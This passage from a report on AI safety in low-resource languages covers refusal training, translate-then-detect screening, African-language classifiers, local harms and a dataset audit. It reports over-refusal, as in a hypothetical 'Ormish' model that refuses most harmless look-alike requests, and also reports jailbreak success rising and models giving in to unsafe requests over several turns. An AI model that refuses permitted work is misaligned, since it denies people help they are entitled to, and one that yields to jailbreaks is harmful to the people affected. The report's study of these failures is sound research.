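| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 21% | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 19% | 15% | 8% |

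Unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly in both Llama models, by six and seven prompts, although Liang and colleagues describe the reductions as consistent. The increases could be chance, but there was clearly no improvement. The edit works better as an addition to training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the training method MPO cut unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 25, and adding the edit brought them down to 11.

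The formula also suggests that the edit should fail when harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes produce nearly the same activations, because no single change can then move one group and leave the other in place. Balani and Panda found something close to this overlap in Amharic. The method has not yet been tested under those conditions, because none of its eight languages is African and Hebrew has far more text than Amharic.

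Another risk is that refusals borrowed from a different model can make the trained model easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. Ambiguous, borderline refusals contributed to the increase, and filtering them out reduced it.

### Checking requests outside the model

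A company that can't change a model can still screen its inputs, for example by translating each request into English and running an English safety check. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach for toxic language and found that in 13 of 16 languages it beat classifiers trained on different data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that translation helps in most low-resource languages. But the benefit was smaller in languages with fewer resources and worse machine translation, which are the ones where developers most need the method.

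The choice of checker and translator also matters. In six of seven cases in low-resource languages, a conventional classifier did better on the translated text than a language model acting as judge. General-purpose language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Models fine-tuned for translation refused less often, but using them could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. These results are for toxic language, which is usually easier to spot than a politely worded request for a poison, so they may overstate how well the method would catch dangerous requests.

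The alternative is a classifier that reads the language directly, and it can be small. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter classifier that was competitive with Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma in ten African languages, though it still did better in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can apply written safety policies in African languages, also found that every family of models scored highest in English. One model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, reached an F1 score of 97.3 in English, which gives little idea of how it would do in Hausa.

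Classifiers can also learn the wrong cue. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which they give any text in a non-Latin script a higher unsafe score, so a recipe request in Amharic could trigger a warning. HaloGuard's training data is designed to remove this shortcut, and the smallest HaloGuard model scored 86.1 on a test in 17 languages. But the test includes neither Hausa nor Swahili, so a good "multilingual" score may be weak evidence of performance in either.

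Outside checks, such as a separate classifier, suit a company that runs its own service. They do little for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. Developers of such models have more reason to change the model itself. The calibrated gate of Aziz and colleagues adds at most 2.2% to the time an answer takes, but users can easily remove it too.

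### Harms specific to a place

Translated safety data covers harms that English speakers thought to write down. A translated prompt about an extremist group usually names a group known to English speakers. The data won't mention a local militia, a slur used in one region or a dangerous product sold in one country's markets. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

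More pretraining text doesn't reliably solve this either. A product's dangers may be common knowledge among people who rarely write about it online. Even if the web describes a militia, the model still needs examples of which requests about it to refuse and which to answer, such as a student's question about its history.

*How I Aligned Your Model* offers some evidence that local examples reveal different failures. Neuwinger and colleagues compared pairs of harmful prompts that were identical except that one used a generic name and the other a local name. The two versions elicited harmful behaviour about equally often, but often on different requests. Of all the harmful behaviours that either version elicited, only 40% to 45% appeared with both. A developer who tests only translations will therefore miss some failures.

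Neuwinger and colleagues argue for producing such data automatically and at scale. Recruiting native speakers to write harmful prompts is slow and expensive, and projects that do so rarely cover many low-resource languages. Their templates turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million. For the local versions, Gemma-4-31B wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing groups, events and institutions that could fill the blanks in the templates.

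This is the most practical way to cover dozens of languages, but a card can contain only what Gemma learned in training. The less its training data included about a place, the less useful the card will be, which is the original problem again. Neuwinger and colleagues refined the method on a few languages they knew and then generated every card automatically. Raters gave the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but the ratings covered no African language.

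Community-built data can help address this weakness because speakers know which euphemisms people use for suicide and which insults have led to violence. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) keeps people involved to preserve harmful expressions that ordinary translation would soften. *CREST* (2025), a classifier trained on machine-translated data, covers many languages cheaply, but its developers acknowledge that translation may lose cultural cues.

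The two approaches could work together. Local speakers could write the cards and a few hundred original prompts, and the templates could turn these into many more prompts. That would use the speakers' limited time for the work the generating model does worst.

### What data exists

Developers may find less usable data than published descriptions suggest. Lemofouet and colleagues found a growing number of regional datasets, especially for South and Southeast Asia, but far fewer for African languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets and recorded how each produced its Hausa, Swahili or French material.

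| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

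Neither African language has native data on self-harm or sexual content, where people often speak indirectly and translation is most likely to miss the meaning. But the gaps don't simply follow how much text a language has. Swahili has native misinformation data, prompted by a Kenyan election, while French has none.

Most of the native Hausa data is labelled social media posts. AfriHate, for example, has 6,644 Hausa tweets, with good agreement among labellers. Such data can train a classifier to detect hate speech, but it contains no requests or answers, so it can't directly teach a model what to refuse. A Hausa hate-speech filter could therefore be built now, but refusal training needs new data.

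Some of the data is also missing or poor. Onuoha and colleagues found that *TukaBench* describes 986 Hausa prompts but had released only 300. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets and released none. In *UbuntuGuard*, the translated Hausa policies scored 66.4 for quality, below the project's own threshold of 70, while the Swahili policies scored 93.3. If a classifier does badly on those Hausa policies, the translation may be part of the reason.

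Marx and Dunaiski showed that models often give in to unsafe requests over several turns, but Onuoha and colleagues also found no multi-turn safety data by native speakers in Hausa or Swahili. They recommend funding it directly. Their search followed citations and may have missed local work, and only one person rated each dataset, so the table is a guide rather than a full inventory. Smaller languages may have no safety data to audit; Faruna found none for Igala in established datasets.

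### Diagnosing two invented languages

Aziz and colleagues recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a fix. If it does, a small amount of data may be enough. If it doesn't, the model has to learn better representations first. This is sound advice, provided the test includes look-alikes.

Suppose a developer has a model that refuses well in English and poorly in two invented languages, Velic and Ormish. A full diagnosis could go like this:

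1. Native speakers write ordinary requests in each language. The model states the goal of each request in English and then answers it, which tests reading and writing separately.
2. The speakers write harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. The developer trains a classifier on the model's activations for some of them, in that language and at every layer, and measures the AUROC on the rest.
3. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 new examples. Half pair a harmful request with a refusal, and half pair a look-alike with a helpful answer.
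4. The developer tests the original and the copy on 200 unseen prompts of each kind and compares their selectivity.

All the results below are made up for illustration.

| Measurement | Velic | Ormish |
|---|---|---|
| Goals stated correctly in English | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary requests answered usefully | 71% | 12% |
| AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| AUROC against look-alikes | 0.91 | 0.57 |
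| Attack success rate, before → after | 55% → 8% | 16% → 4% |
| Harmful prompts refused, before → after | 22% → 88% | 18% → 79% |
| Look-alikes refused, before → after | 6% → 13% | 15% → 71% |
| Selectivity, before → after | 16 → 75 | 3 → 8 |

Judged by attack success rate alone, the safety data worked in both languages, but the results differed in selectivity. The model learned which requests to refuse in Velic, whereas in Ormish it mostly learned to refuse requests in general. The final selectivity score in Ormish was 8, with a margin of error of about 8 points at 200 prompts of each kind, so the true value could be close to zero. This problem would not have been visible from the AUROC against ordinary prompts, which was a seemingly good 0.93.

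For Velic, the developer should pay for more safety examples, starting with local harms that the first 1,000 didn't cover. Extra pretraining text would still improve the model's answers, but the developer can improve safety before adding it.

For Ormish, the developer shouldn't release the fine-tuned copy, which refuses most innocent questions on sensitive topics. It should spend the money on Ormish text first. In the meantime, a translator that handles Ormish well could screen requests, or translate them so the model can answer in English. If no such translator exists, users would lose little if the developer limited the service, because the model gives useful answers to only 12% of ordinary requests.

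These measures will often disagree. A model might state goals correctly and score a high AUROC, yet gain nothing from training on the examples. The developer should then check the examples for translation errors and check whether the model can write the language at all, which was Qwen3-8B's problem in Swahili. If AUROC is low but training greatly improves selectivity, the training result deserves more trust, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model can use.

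Outside researchers can't read a closed model's activations, but they can ask it to state the goal of each request and measure its refusals. The model's developer can run every step. The fine-tuning run is small compared with continued pretraining, so it is worth doing before paying for a large text collection. It is also worth repeating after the model has been trained on that text, to see whether the new text has made the same 1,000 examples more useful.
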